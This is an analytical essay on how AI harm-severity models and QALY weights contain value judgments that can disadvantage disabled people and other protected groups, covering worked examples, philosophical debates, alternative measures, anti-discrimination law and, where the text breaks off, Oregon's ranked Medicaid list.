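# Hidden value judgments in AI estimates of harm, and how they act as proxies for protected traits

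## How an AI system's estimate of harm contains value judgments

Many AI systems choose between actions, or advise people who do. A program may rank patients for treatment, steer a car around an obstacle or tell a repair crew where to go first. To compare actions, such a system needs an objective, which is the quantity its developers build or train it to maximize or minimize. When the aim is to prevent harm, the objective is usually some total of harm, so the system needs a number for how bad each possible outcome is. A harm-severity model supplies those numbers, and it can be a formula, a trained model or a set of ratings that people assigned by hand.

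An AI system's estimate of harm is partly a measurement and partly a value judgment. Almost anyone would agree that a broken hip is worse than a sprained wrist, but how many sprained wrists equal one broken hip depends on values, and a program that adds up injuries has to use some ratio. Because some harms fall mainly on disabled people, older people or one racial group, that ratio can give one group's losses more weight than another's, even if the system has no record of anyone's disability, age or race.

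The usual calculation multiplies and adds. For each action, the system takes every person and every outcome that might befall them, multiplies the probability of the outcome by its severity, and sums the results:

Expected harm of action a = Σ (over people i) Σ (over outcomes o) P(o | a, i) × s(o)

Here P(o | a, i) is the probability that person i suffers outcome o if the system takes action a, and s(o) is the severity weight, which sets how much one kind of harm counts relative to another. A system that minimizes expected harm picks the action with the smallest total.

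The EU's AI Act also defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out that the Act leaves open what "probability", "severity" and "combination" mean, and that neither its impact assessment nor the European Commission's later guidelines give a method for calculating risk. They call the choice of method political.

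### A lift and a broadband line

An invented example shows how much one weight can affect a decision. One repair crew is on duty and can fix only one of two faults before morning. A lift outage affects 100 people, many of them wheelchair users, and a broadband outage affects 300 other people. Both outages have already happened, so each has a probability of 1. The scheduling program receives only the type of each fault and the number of people it affects.

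| Weight per person, lift | Weight per person, broadband | Harm if the lift stays broken | Harm if broadband stays down | Crew goes first to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 100 × 0.3 = 30 | 300 × 0.05 = 15 | the lift |
| 0.03 | 0.05 | 100 × 0.03 = 3 | 300 × 0.05 = 15 | the broadband line |

The faults and the people are the same in both rows. Changing one weight reverses the priority, even though the program never had access to anyone's disability status. The priority switches at a lift weight of 0.15, where both totals equal 15.

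Data can settle part of this. Engineers can estimate how long each repair will take, and a survey can count the residents who cannot use stairs and how many of them will miss work or a medical appointment. Better evidence improves these estimates of how likely and how large each harm is. However, deciding how much a missed appointment counts against an evening without internet requires a value judgment. People can give good reasons for one answer over another, but more data about lifts or cables will not settle the question.

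Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues (2025), in *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling of infectious disease*, kept the two parts in separate equations. Their factual part is an epidemic model with figures for Melbourne: 4,395,000 people under 70 and 605,000 aged 70 or over. It predicts infections and the hospital days that follow. An infection costs an unvaccinated older person about 0.08 expected days in hospital, some thirty times the figure for a younger one. The other part is a loss function, which is an objective that a program tries to make small:

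Loss = (1 − w₁ − w₂) × total burden + w₁ × inequality in illness + w₂ × inequality in vaccine side effects

The total burden covers illness and side effects in both age groups. The inequality terms measure how far each group's burden departs from an equal burden per head, and the researchers rescale every term to run from 0 to 1. They call a choice of the weights w₁ and w₂ an "ethical framework". They kept the epidemic model fixed, varied the weights, and searched for the best share of each age group to vaccinate. The outcomes of the best strategy changed with the weights. The model is simple, so this is weak evidence about real vaccination policy, but it clearly shows that the value judgment is in the weights.

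Most systems do not state their value judgments so plainly. In *How do you quantify morality?* (2016), a post on the blog mathbabe, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil considered a Los Angeles program for finding abused children. Officials who rely on it can mistakenly take a child from parents who would never have hurt the child, or leave a child with parents who will. O'Neil argued that designers must decide how serious these harms are relative to each other before they optimize anything, and that this is a moral decision.

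Suppose a wrongful removal of a child counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed case of abuse counts as k. Removal then has the lower expected harm whenever the probability of abuse is above 1/(1 + k), which is 50% if k is 1 and 10% if k is 9. An agency that acts at any fixed probability has therefore in effect adopted a ratio between the two harms, whether or not anybody there discussed one.

A system's mistakes are less reliable evidence of how it weighs harms. Michigan's automated detector of unemployment fraud accused more than 20,000 innocent people, and O'Neil took this as a sign that the program greatly undercounted the harm of a false accusation. She also granted that it was "probably just a bad program". A model that gave this harm proper weight but was inaccurate could make the same errors.

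### Five choices in every severity model

The severity weight is the most visible place for a value judgment, but there are others. Anyone who builds a harm-severity model has to decide:

1. which outcome to count;
2. over what period, and against what baseline, to measure a loss;
3. how much each outcome weighs;
4. whose ratings set the weight;
5. how to add harms to different people.

Designers often cannot measure the outcome they care about, so they choose something they can measure, called the target variable, and train a model to predict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a law school that wants students with legal ability but must rely partly on admissions test scores. Even a target that sounds definite requires a decision. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) notes that creditors must choose how many months of missed payments count as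 a "default".

The choice of target can hurt a group for no good reason. As Passi and Barocas observed in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), an employer may choose a target that serves the business when another would serve it equally well and exclude fewer people from a protected group. *FairTargetSim* (2024) lets users see this effect by defining a "good" employee in two ways. The simulator builds a model for each definition from real psychometric test data and shows how the two differ in fairness and performance. In the repair example, the company might count complaints because it already keeps a log of them. It would then judge which fault is worse by the number of complaints, and would not count stranded residents who had given up complaining.

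A broken lift is a nuisance for an evening, but over a week it can cut a person off from food and medicine. A model that estimates harm over one night can therefore rank it differently against other faults than a model that estimates harm over seven.

The baseline is harder to notice. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, define harm as a shortfall in utility, a number for how good an outcome is for a person. They set a default utility that marks what counts as acceptable. The amount of harm is how far the outcome's utility falls below either the default or the utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. In their example, the custom is to tip $20 on a $100 restaurant bill. A diner who has $30 and leaves $20 does the waiter no harm, although the waiter would have preferred $30. A diner who has only $5 and leaves all of it also does no harm, because they could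 not have left more.

In their next example, a doctor chooses between medication and surgery. Medication keeps the patient stable but doesn't cure them, which has a utility of 0.5. Surgery cures the patient completely, for a utility of 1, but carries a probability p of death, which has a utility of 0. If p is 10% and the default is full health, medication does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.1, so the recommendation is surgery. But if the patient has lived with the medication for years and the default is 0.5, medication does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.05, so the recommendation changes to medication even though the medical facts are the same.

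The choice of baseline matters a good deal for disabled people. If the baseline is full health, a chronic condition counts as a continuing loss, but if it is the person's present condition, the same life counts as no loss. The second baseline may be more respectful, but under it, improving the person's situation would not reduce the harm that a harm-minimizing program measures. If the lift had been out since spring and the baseline were how residents now live, one more night without it would count as zero harm. Beckers and colleagues offer no formula for finding the right default and call for empirical and philosophical work on what determines it.

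Estimates of harm in the same case can differ depending on the baseline. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares each action with a default action. In its medical example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, yet doctors prefer Treatment 1. With "no treatment" as the default, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues compare all three options together, with a cure as the default, and get 16% for Treatment 1 and 20% for Treatment 2.

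One objection to Richens, Beard and Thompson's account is that a hospital could avoid all harm by treating no one. The objection is fair against using no treatment as the baseline for harm, but weaker against their whole proposal, because they maximize expected utility minus λ times expected harm, where λ expresses how averse to harm the user is. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5. No treatment therefore scores higher only when λ is above 3, and someone still has to choose λ.

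**How much each outcome weighs.** The lift example depended on this choice. Leaving an outcome out of a model gives it a weight of zero, and O'Neil noticed that people who argue from only one of two harms are assuming a ratio of zero or infinity. Weights can also be assigned to groups of people rather than types of injury. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, gives each group of stakeholders its own severity value, so anyone can see from the inputs how the groups are ranked.

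An estimate of harm depends on whose ratings it uses. Suppose the repair company asks residents how bad a lift outage is. Wheelchair users answer 0.3, and everyone else, expecting to take the stairs, answers 0.03. If one respondent in ten uses a wheelchair, the average is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.057. This is well under the tipping point of 0.15, so the crew goes to the broadband line. If the company had asked only the people who depend on the lift, the crew would have gone to the lift, though neither survey contains an error. Health economists face the same question of whose ratings should set the weights in the quality-adjusted life year, a unit that combines length of life with its quality.

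The people who estimate an AI system's risk sometimes have a stake in the result. Under the AI Act, companies carry out some of the risk assessments that determine how strictly the Act regulates their own systems. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks a method that yields a low score. They infer this danger from the Act's incentives and do not report a case of it.

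The simplest way to combine harm across people is to add it up. Beckers and colleagues note that a sum treats one person's harm of 1 as identical to another's. It also lets small harms to many people outweigh a grave harm to a few. If a moderate headache has any weight above zero, enough headaches will outweigh a premature death. With the original weights of 0.3 and 0.05, the crew would leave the lift broken once the broadband outage reached 601 people.

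Adding up harms also leaves out who bears them. Beckers and colleagues imagine two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Under one policy, those people are chosen at random, and under the other, they all come from a single identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans. The totals are equal, but most people would judge the policies very differently. Similarly, a policy that is certain to harm one known person has the same expected harm as a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of that harm.

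Their remedy is to penalize policies that single out certain groups, which the designers list in advance. If a policy's average harm to a listed group exceeds its average harm to everyone by more than a margin β, the model adds a penalty α to the policy's total harm. A large α rules out any policy that burdens a listed group in this way, provided some other policy burdens none. If every policy burdens at least one listed group, the model compares them by total harm without the penalty. The choices of list, margin and penalty size are further value judgments.

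A fairness penalty of this kind also misses harm that the severity weights have already shrunk, because it only catches harm that falls unevenly as the model measures it. In the lift example, suppose wheelchair users are on the list and β is 0.1. With a lift weight of 0.3, leaving the lift broken causes them an average harm of 0.3, compared with 0.075 across all 400 people, so the penalty applies. With a weight of 0.03, the averages are 0.03 and 0.0075. The gap is far inside the margin, so the penalty doesn't apply and the crew still goes to the broadband line.

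### Protected traits and discrimination

A protected trait is a characteristic, such as disability, race, sex or age, that law or ethics limits as a reason for treating people unequally. The UK's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine, and its definition of race includes nationality. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage. The Act allows such a rule if whoever applies it can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The same defence applies to direct discrimination by age. The Act also requires service providers to take reasonable steps to remove a substantial disadvantage for disabled people.

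The repair program with the 0.03 weight does not appear to discriminate directly, since a parent with a pram waits for the same lift. But its table of weights applies to everyone and leaves wheelchair users stranded more often than others. A resident could argue that this is indirect discrimination, and the company would then have to defend the weight itself. Pointing to the formula would not help, because the formula's result depends on the weight.

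American lawyers call the two kinds of discrimination disparate treatment and disparate impact, and the second is now in dispute. The US Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money. The federal health department did the same on July 24, 2026 (LeadingAge, *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*, 2026). Fourteen state attorneys general reply in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that agencies cannot rewrite laws that Congress passed and that unjustified disparate impact remains unlawful. Title VI does not cover disability, so neither change affects the rules on disability.

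A proxy is a variable, score or label that stands in for something else, here a protected trait. The standard example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a lender whose program has no data on race but learns to rely on ZIP codes, which correlate with race because of housing segregation. A less familiar example is a severity weight, which might also be a proxy. The people affected by a "lift outage" include many wheelchair users, and the weight assigned to that label determines how much their trouble counts. Scholars disagree about whether correlation with a trait is enough to make something a proxy for it, so it is debatable whether this weight is a proxy for disability.

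## The quality-adjusted life year and the value of disabled people's lives

Health economists were putting numbers on disability with the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) long before anyone trained a model to do so. Health services use the QALY to decide which treatments to pay for, and an AI system built to do patients the most good could use it too. Its estimates would then be open to a dispute about disabled people's lives that goes back at least to 1987, when the philosopher John Harris attacked the QALY.

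One QALY is one year of life in full health. To calculate QALYs, analysts multiply the number of years spent in a given condition by a health-state weight, which rates the quality of life in that condition on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Ten years at a weight of 0.8 make 8 QALYs. To compare two treatments, analysts divide the difference in cost by the difference in QALYs. If a new drug costs £30,000 more than the old one and adds 2 QALYs, it costs £15,000 per additional QALY, and a health service with a limit of £20,000 per QALY would buy it.

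A harm-severity model uses the weight to set both how bad it rates a disability and how much it counts a disabled person as losing by dying. The harm of living for a year with a condition is 1 minus the weight, so a weight of 0.8 gives a harm of 0.2. The harm of dying a year early is the weight itself, because that is what the lost year would have counted for. Most objections to the QALY concern the loss from dying.

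### Where the weights come from

Researchers get the weights from surveys. The simplest method is a rating scale, on which people score a condition from 0 to 100. Economists often prefer questions that force a choice, because people can rate a condition without giving anything up.

In a standard gamble, respondents choose between living with the condition for certain and taking a treatment that either restores full health or kills them at once. The researcher varies the odds until the respondent has no preference. Someone who would accept a 20% risk of death, but no more, gives the condition a weight of 0.8. In a time trade-off, respondents choose between a longer life with the condition and a shorter one in full health. If eight healthy years seem as good as ten years with the condition, the weight is again 0.8.

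Some people would rather die than live in certain conditions, and the time trade-off gives those conditions negative weights. In an example from *The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021), a respondent judges five years in full health to be as good as ten years in full health followed by ten years in the condition. Then 5 = 10 + 10w, so the weight w is −0.5. Negative weights have no natural lower limit, so researchers usually set one at −1, which Schneider calls rather arbitrary.

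No survey could ask about every illness, so researchers use short questionnaires that sort people into a manageable number of health states. The EQ-5D-3L, one of the best known, asks about five aspects of health with three possible answers each, which makes 3⁵ = 243 states. The UK set of weights for these states, derived from the British public's answers, ranks 84 of them below death. The share of states ranked below death runs from 2% in Zimbabwe's set to 60% in Singapore's. Schneider estimates that about 1.5% of adults in England were living in a state that the UK set ranks below death.

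People who live in these states mostly disagree. When Swedish researchers asked about 45,000 people to value their own current health, the lowest weight for any state was 0.34, so none was rated worse than death. Schneider explains the difference by saying that healthy people who imagine a disability think about what they would lose at first and overlook what would stay the same. Other writers doubt the patients' answers, because people who have lowered their expectations may underrate what better health would do for them. That is a reasonable worry when the disagreement is between 0.6 and 0.8, but it is much harder to believe when someone wants to go on living with a condition weighted below zero.

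The wording of the questionnaire also affects the weight. The worst answer to the mobility question on the EQ-5D-3L is "confined to bed", and no answer mentions a wheelchair, so some wheelchair users choose that answer. Bray, Spencer and Edwards (2020) point out in *Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment* that, under the UK set, this answer alone limits a person's weight to 0.336, even if they get about easily and have no other health problem. The paper also cites research in which people born with mobility impairments did not necessarily think that mobility had much effect on their quality of life, provided they had suitable equipment.

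### A choice between 192 and 160 QALYs

The philosopher Lasse Nielsen (2025) illustrates the effect on disabled patients with an example in *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination*. A health service can afford only one of two life-extending programs. Each treats ten patients for a different disease. One patient in program A is disabled, and five in program B are. Patients without a disability gain 20 years. Disabled patients gain 15, because the disability shortens their lives, and each of those years has a weight of 0.8.

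| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without a disability | 9 × 20 × 1 = 180 | 5 × 20 × 1 = 100 |
| Disabled patients | 1 × 15 × 0.8 = 12 | 5 × 15 × 0.8 = 60 |
| **Total QALYs** | **192** | **160** |
| Life years, with no quality weight | 195 | 175 |

Program A yields 32 more QALYs than program B only because it has fewer disabled patients. Treating a disabled patient yields 12 QALYs instead of 20, and program B has four more disabled patients, so its total is 4 × 8 = 32 QALYs lower.

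Part of this gap comes from shorter lives and part from the quality weight. Without the weight, the programs yield 195 and 175 life years, so lifespan accounts for 20 of the 32 and quality for the other 12. But the split depends on the order of the calculation. If every patient gained 20 years and only the weight differed, the totals would be 196 and 180, so quality would account for 16 and lifespan for the other 16.

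Dropping the quality weight would therefore narrow the gap without changing the decision. The weight alone determines the choice only when lifespans are equal. Both programs would then add 200 years of life, but a service that counted QALYs would still choose A.

### Double jeopardy and the replies to it

Harris and others have raised an objection known as double jeopardy. Disabled people already have a disadvantage, which then counts against them in QALY calculations when they need treatment for something else. In Nielsen's example, the disability is unrelated to the disease that the programs treat, yet it lowers the patients' priority.

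Defenders of the QALY reply that the weights reflect what people want. Most people say they would give up some of their remaining life for better health, which implies that a year in poor health is worth less to them than a year in good health. This is a good reason to use the weights when one patient is choosing between two treatments, but a weaker one when a health service is choosing between patients, because survey respondents weren't asked about that kind of choice. As Schneider notes, a person might say they would rather be dead than confined to bed, and still be dismayed to learn that their answer counted against treating people who are bedridden. In another survey method, the person trade-off, respondents do choose between groups of patients, but the standard weights do not come from it.

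Nielsen reports a different reply from the philosopher Greg Bognar. He argues that critics have shown cost-effectiveness analysis could discriminate, but have wrongly concluded that it does. In practice, analysts compare treatments for the same condition and use averages for everyone who has it. If a drug is judged cost-effective, disabled and non-disabled patients can both get it. Nielsen accepts much of this description of practice, under which the choice between 192 and 160 QALYs rarely arises in quite that form.

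Bognar's reply works less well when the condition being treated is itself disabling, because nearly all the patients then have low weights. Schneider cites a 2019 appraisal by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on what to fund. NICE was assessing nusinersen, a drug for the muscle-wasting disease spinal muscular atrophy. For one subgroup of patients, four of the seven living states in the economic model had negative weights, so the longer patients survived in those states, the fewer QALYs the drug appeared to produce.

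An average can also hide a negative weight. In an example of Schneider's, Bob and Claire have the same disease, with weights of 0.2 and 0.4, and a new treatment would give each of them ten more years, an average gain of 3 QALYs. If the treatment costs an extra £38,000 per patient, it costs about £12,700 per QALY, which is under a limit of £20,000. If the group also includes Alice, who has the same disease and a weight of −0.1, the average gain falls to 1.67 QALYs, the cost per QALY rises to about £22,800, and none of the three gets the treatment. With a weight of 0 for Alice, the cost would have been £19,000 per QALY and all three would have received it. Officials who saw only the average would not know that the treatment was refused because one patient's life was rated as worse than death.

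Bognar's defense also depends on how the QALY is used. A program that ranked individual patients by their expected QALYs would make the comparison that he says analysts avoid.

The most serious reply is that a health service that disregards effectiveness gets less health for its money, so some other patients go without treatment. Nielsen agrees that this is a real moral loss, although he thinks other considerations can outweigh it. In his example, choosing program B gives up 20 years of life, which is a loss by almost anyone's standards. The remaining 12 QALYs are a loss only if 0.8 is a fair measure of what a year of a disabled person's life is worth, which the critics deny. The reply is therefore a better argument for counting lifespan than for counting quality of life.

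### Counting years but not their quality

Nielsen defends that distinction, arguing that it is easier to justify giving disabled patients lower priority because they will live for less time than because their lives are supposedly worse. He cites surveys suggesting that the public agrees, but the distinction is surprisingly difficult to explain.

The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that someone whose only alternative to death is a life rated at 0.5 may reasonably want that life as much as another person wants a life rated at 1, and may spend and suffer as much to get it. The same person can consistently want a cure, and even risk death for the chance of one. This explains how a disabled person can rate their own health at 0.5 without having only half as much to lose by dying, so it is a good answer to the claim that the weights merely reflect people's preferences.

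But the argument applies equally to lifespan. A person who can have only five more years may want them as much as someone else wants ten. If only the strength of that wish matters, each patient has an equal claim, and Nielsen's two programs tie at ten patients each. Some people would accept this result, but the argument doesn't justify counting years while ignoring quality.

Kamm therefore adds an argument from equal respect. Disability is part of what a person's life is like as they live it, whereas any kind of person can have a long or short life. Ranking patients by disability therefore treats them differently because of the kind of people they are, while ranking them by lifespan does not. Nielsen objects that Kamm has not explained which features of a life should be excluded when ranking patients, or why disability is one of them. If the explanation is that counting disability would be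 disrespectful, the argument is circular.

Samuel Kerstein, another philosopher, starts from the claim that a person's worth does not vary with their health. He argues that respecting something valuable often involves preserving it, so a health service should try to keep people alive for as many years as it can, whatever their quality of life. Nielsen replies that the same reasoning would support stopping people from smoking or taking up dangerous sports. Most of us would think that such bans failed to respect them as persons.

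Nielsen's own argument is that health services should do as much good as they can, but measure it in a way that people could accept whatever their own position. If only one of two strangers can be rescued, he argues, nobody can judge whose life matters more to them, even with full knowledge of their plans and preferences. Nor can anyone judge how much a disability reduces someone's interest in living. But he thinks years of life should count, because extending a life is a kind of rescue and an impartial person has reason to rescue as much as possible. He compares this to giving a piano to one of two equally keen children. If one could play it for ten years and the other for only one, the first should get it, and it makes little difference which of them plays better.

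The comparison assumes that a year at the piano is worth the same to both children. Applied to survival, it assumes that a year of life is worth the same to everyone, which is itself a judgment about how much other people's lives matter to them. But Nielsen has just argued that we lack the authority to make such judgments. Treating every year as equal may still be a fair rule, but its fairness has to be defended directly.

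His argument also covers only the extension of life. A health service also has to decide whether to buy painkillers and hip replacements, which it cannot do without some rating of quality of life. Nielsen does not deny that disabilities can be bad for people, and he concludes only that ranking by lifespan is more justifiable than ranking by quality, even if neither turns out to be justified. In his own example, disabled patients would still lose out under a lifespan ranking, by 195 life years to 175.

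### Why a higher weight can hurt disabled people

Giving life with a disability a higher weight raises the value of keeping disabled people alive, but it also lowers the value of treating the disability. With a weight of w, ten more years of life with the disability count for 10 × w, while curing it for ten years counts for 10 × (1 − w).

| Weight for life with the disability | QALYs from ten more years of life | QALYs from a cure lasting ten years |
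|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 10, so any increase in one column reduces the other by the same amount. A low weight can even put disabled patients ahead. Schneider calculates that under the UK set, moving a person from a state worse than death to full health for one year can be worth 1.59 QALYs, while an extra year for someone already in full health is worth 1. He doesn't think this advantage for some patients excuses the disadvantage for others.

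Surveying disabled people instead of the general public would therefore shift the problem without removing it. The figure of 1.59 implies a weight of −0.59. Suppose people living in that state rated it at 0.34, the lowest weight in the Swedish set. Ten more years of life would then count as a gain of 3.4 QALYs instead of a loss of 5.9, but the value of a ten-year cure would fall from 15.9 QALYs to 6.6. The lower figure may well be right for a stable disability that people live with contentedly. It is more worrying for people with a painful disease who are waiting for a health service to approve a drug, because it lowers the estimated benefit of treating them.

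Bray and colleagues note that the EQ-5D mobility question covers only walking, a fault that the newer five-level version is unlikely to correct. A wheelchair that lets someone leave the house might therefore add no QALYs on that question, while the person's life still carries a low weight because they cannot walk.

### Three alternatives to the QALY

As long as one number does both jobs, this trade-off is unavoidable. Several economists have proposed measures that separate the value of staying alive from the value of better health:

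- **Equal value of life years gained (EVL)** counts every added year as 1, whoever lives it. Improvements in quality also count, but only over the time that patients would have survived anyway.
- **Health years in total (HYT)** also counts every added year as 1, and counts improvements in quality over the whole of the longer life.
- **Generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE)** keeps a quality weight but compares it with the person's own quality of life before the illness. It also treats a given improvement as more valuable to people whose quality of life is low.

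*A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* (Lakdawalla and Doctor, 2024) gives an example with two periods. Everyone lives through the first period and then falls ill. With the existing treatment, patients have a 10% chance of surviving the second period, and with the new one they are certain to survive. The illness lowers quality of life by a fifth, from 1 to 0.8 for patients with no earlier disability and from 0.5 to 0.4 for disabled patients. Neither treatment changes this loss in quality of life.

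In the table, S and Q are survival and quality of life under the existing treatment, S′ and Q′ are the same under the new one, and Q₀ is quality of life before the illness. W converts quality of life into utility, and here W(Q) is proportional to Q^0.72. The EVL and HYT formulas apply when the new treatment extends life; otherwise, both measures equal ordinary QALYs.

| Measure | Gain in the second period | No earlier disability | Earlier disability |
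|---|---|---|---|
| QALY | S′Q′ − SQ | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| EVL | (S′ − S) + S(Q′ − Q) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| HYT | (S′ − S) + S′(Q′ − Q) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GRACE | [S′W(Q′) − SW(Q)] / W(Q₀) | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Survival rises by 90 percentage points in both groups, yet the QALY figure for disabled patients is half as large. All three alternatives remove this difference, but they have drawbacks.

Under EVL, the quality of the added years makes no difference. Suppose patients would die at once without treatment. One drug would give them nine years in full health, and another would give them ten years at a quality weight of 0.5. EVL scores the drugs at 9 and 10, so it ranks the second drug higher, although most patients would probably choose the first. Lakdawalla and Doctor cite a proof that a ranking built on this principle can place one policy above another that every member of society prefers.

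HYT gives a better result in this case, scoring the good years at 9 + 9 = 18 and the poor ones at 10 + 5 = 15. But it counts an added year once for being alive and again for its quality, so its totals no longer measure years of healthy life, and a health service could not simply apply its old price limit to them.

Both measures can also rank the same drugs inconsistently as treatments improve. In another of Lakdawalla and Doctor's examples, drugs Y and Z are both better than an old treatment, X. Measured against X, Z looks better than Y, with an EVL gain of 2.84 to Y's 2.61. But once Y is the standard treatment and Z is measured against it, Z scores −0.09. Patients have a better quality of life on Y, but EVL counts that advantage only over the time that patients on the comparison treatment survive, and almost nobody on X survives for long. HYT produces a similar reversal. With either measure,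 but not with ordinary QALYs, a health service could end up with a different drug depending on which one reached the market first.

Lakdawalla helped to develop GRACE, so he has an interest in finding fault with its rivals, though the arithmetic is easy to check. GRACE itself gives equal values only if utility follows a particular kind of curve and disability lowers quality of life by the same proportion before and after the illness. If disability instead takes away a fixed 0.2 at both times, disabled patients go from 0.8 to 0.6, a fall of a quarter instead of a fifth. Their gain drops to 0.73, while the other patients' stays at 0.77. Lakdawalla and Doctor acknowledge that real data may not meet the conditions.

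Like every severity model, GRACE also depends on the choice of a baseline. If a patient was in full health until the illness left them at 0.4, saving them is worth only about 0.47 by the same formula. Saving a patient who was already disabled and ends up in the same state is worth 0.77. GRACE can protect people who were disabled before they fell ill, but it still discounts survival with a disability that the illness caused.

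In return, it largely avoids the two-way effect. Lakdawalla and Phelps (2021) show in *A guide to extending and implementing generalized risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE)* that a given improvement in quality always counts for more when the patient has a permanent disability, and that under some conditions extending that patient's life counts for at least as much as extending anyone else's. The disadvantage is that improvements for people with mild illnesses count for less. The amount a health service should spend on a given improvement could be ten times higher for the most severe conditions than for the mildest.

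Schneider asks only for a rule that no one's extra years ever count as a loss, which is less than any of these measures would deliver. He leaves open whether to achieve this by adjusting the formula or by changing the surveys' respondents and questions. A floor of zero would have saved the treatment for Alice, Bob and Claire, but it would leave the figures of 0.72 and 0.36 unchanged.

### The law in the United States and England

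American law restricts the use of the QALY in several places. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added Section 1182 to the Social Security Act. This section bars Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY limit, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for coverage. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 applies a similar principle to the drug prices that Medicare negotiates. Lakdawalla and Doctor explain that, under this act, officials may not use evidence in a way that places a lower value on extending the lives of elderly, disabled or terminally ill people.

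A broader rule was adopted in 2024 under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits disability discrimination by organizations that receive federal money. The rule, *Value assessment methods* (2024), is section 84.57 of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulations and applies to hospitals, state agencies and other bodies that HHS funds. These bodies may not use "any measure, assessment, or tool" that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability to deny people a service or give them an unequal opportunity to benefit from it. The quoted wording is broad enough to include software.

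The rule covers only the value of extending life, which is one side of the two-way effect. Its wording does not cover a weight that a hospital uses to judge how much a cure or a wheelchair is worth. The rule also comes close to Nielsen's position. A hospital would be discounting the value of life extension if it counted each year of a disabled patient's life as 0.8, but arguably not if it counted every year as 1 and noted that some patients would live for fewer years.

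Section 84.57 of the 2024 rule appears to remain in force as of early December 2026. In May, HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed the rule's requirements for accessible websites and apps by a year. HHS also said it would consider proposing changes to the rule's substance, as Disability Scoop reported in *Feds To Reconsider Rule Barring Disability Discrimination In Healthcare* (2026).

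On September 23 a federal court in Texas struck down the provisions requiring services for disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs. LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026) does not list Section 84.57 among them. The government and the states suing it had jointly requested the order, and according to the National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice’s Proposed Resolution* (2026), their request left the rest of the rule alone. Oregon, which once used quality weights to rank treatments for its Medicaid program, passed its own ban in 2024.

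These rules do not bind private analysts in the same way. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US organization whose reports influence what insurers pay for drugs, was still using the equal-value principle in 2024, according to Lakdawalla and Doctor.

When Schneider wrote in 2021, the standard method at England's NICE was to value treatments in QALYs, using EQ-5D-3L weights that came from the British public. Disabled patients who objected to a decision based on these weights would have to rely on general equality law and argue that the weights discriminate indirectly. The legal question would then be whether using them was a proportionate way to get the most health from a limited budget.

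## Oregon's ranked list of Medicaid treatments

In 1989 Oregon decided to insure more of its poor residents and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. To choose which treatments to drop, a state commission ranked almost all medical treatments by importance, using quality weights much like those in the QALY. The commission's weights and formula were public, so other analysts could recalculate the ranking with different ratings and see which treatments changed rank.

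### More people and fewer treatments

The federal government and the states share the cost of Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes. In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid. *The “Oregon Plan” and the ADA* (Roggin, 1994) reports that the transplants would have cost $1.1 million for about 11 patients a year, and that legislators moved the money to prenatal care for more than 1,500 women. Later that year the state refused to fund a bone marrow transplant for Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukemia. He died after supporters had raised $80,000 of the $100,000 he needed.

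John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was also president of the state senate, wanted a better way to make such choices. *The Oregon Health Plan* (Bodenheimer, 1997) sets out Kitzhaber's reasoning. A state that runs short of Medicaid money can remove people from the program, pay doctors less or cover fewer treatments. Kitzhaber thought that removing people was the worst option and that lower fees would drive doctors away. He therefore preferred to cover fewer treatments, using a ranked list so that the state could cut the least effective ones first.

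The 1989 law opened Medicaid to everyone with an income below the federal poverty level. It also created the Health Services Commission, whose 11 members were five doctors, a nurse, a social worker and four consumers. The commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would set a budget and draw a line on the list where the money ran out. In a shortfall, the state had to find more money or cover fewer treatments, and could not remove people from Medicaid or cut providers' fees.

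The commission held community meetings to find out what Oregonians valued in health care. Two-thirds of the people who came were health care providers, two-thirds were college graduates, and only 5% were Medicaid recipients, whose care would depend on the list. Consumer organizations spoke up for Medicaid patients.

### The formula for net benefit

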